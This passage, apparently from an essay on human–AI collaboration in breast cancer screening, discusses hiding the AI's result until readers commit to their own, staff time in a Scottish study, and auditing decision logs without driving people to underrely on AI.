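Another option is for everyone to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and to reveal it only where it could change the decision. de Vries and colleagues did this in Scotland, where readers saw the AI's result only for the 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged but the readers had decided not to recall. The recorded review times total at most 18 hours, or about 54 hours of staff time if three arbitrators took part in every review. That is no more than five hours of staff time for each of the 11 extra cancers found, not counting further tests for 44 recalled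 women who turned out not to have cancer. Spending 30 seconds looking again at each of the 10,889 women's mammograms would have taken one reader 91 hours.

### Auditing the logs

By logging when people lock their answers and when the AI's answer appears, managers can detect the shortcuts that Zheng and colleagues had to observe in person. But it is easier to find token answers than to get people to replace them with real ones. If managers set a minimum time, people can just wait before they click.

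People who feel watched may also use good advice less. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants answered first and could revise when the AI disagreed. Those in the treatment group rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse answers. Their first answers were no more accurate than other participants' and took no longer. An audit that made people similarly self-conscious could therefore increase underreliance on AI without improving their first judgments.

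Auditors might reduce that risk by telling staff that a correct change counts in their favour. To test whether the audit helps, the organisation could introduce it in some teams before others and compare the accuracy of their first and final answers.
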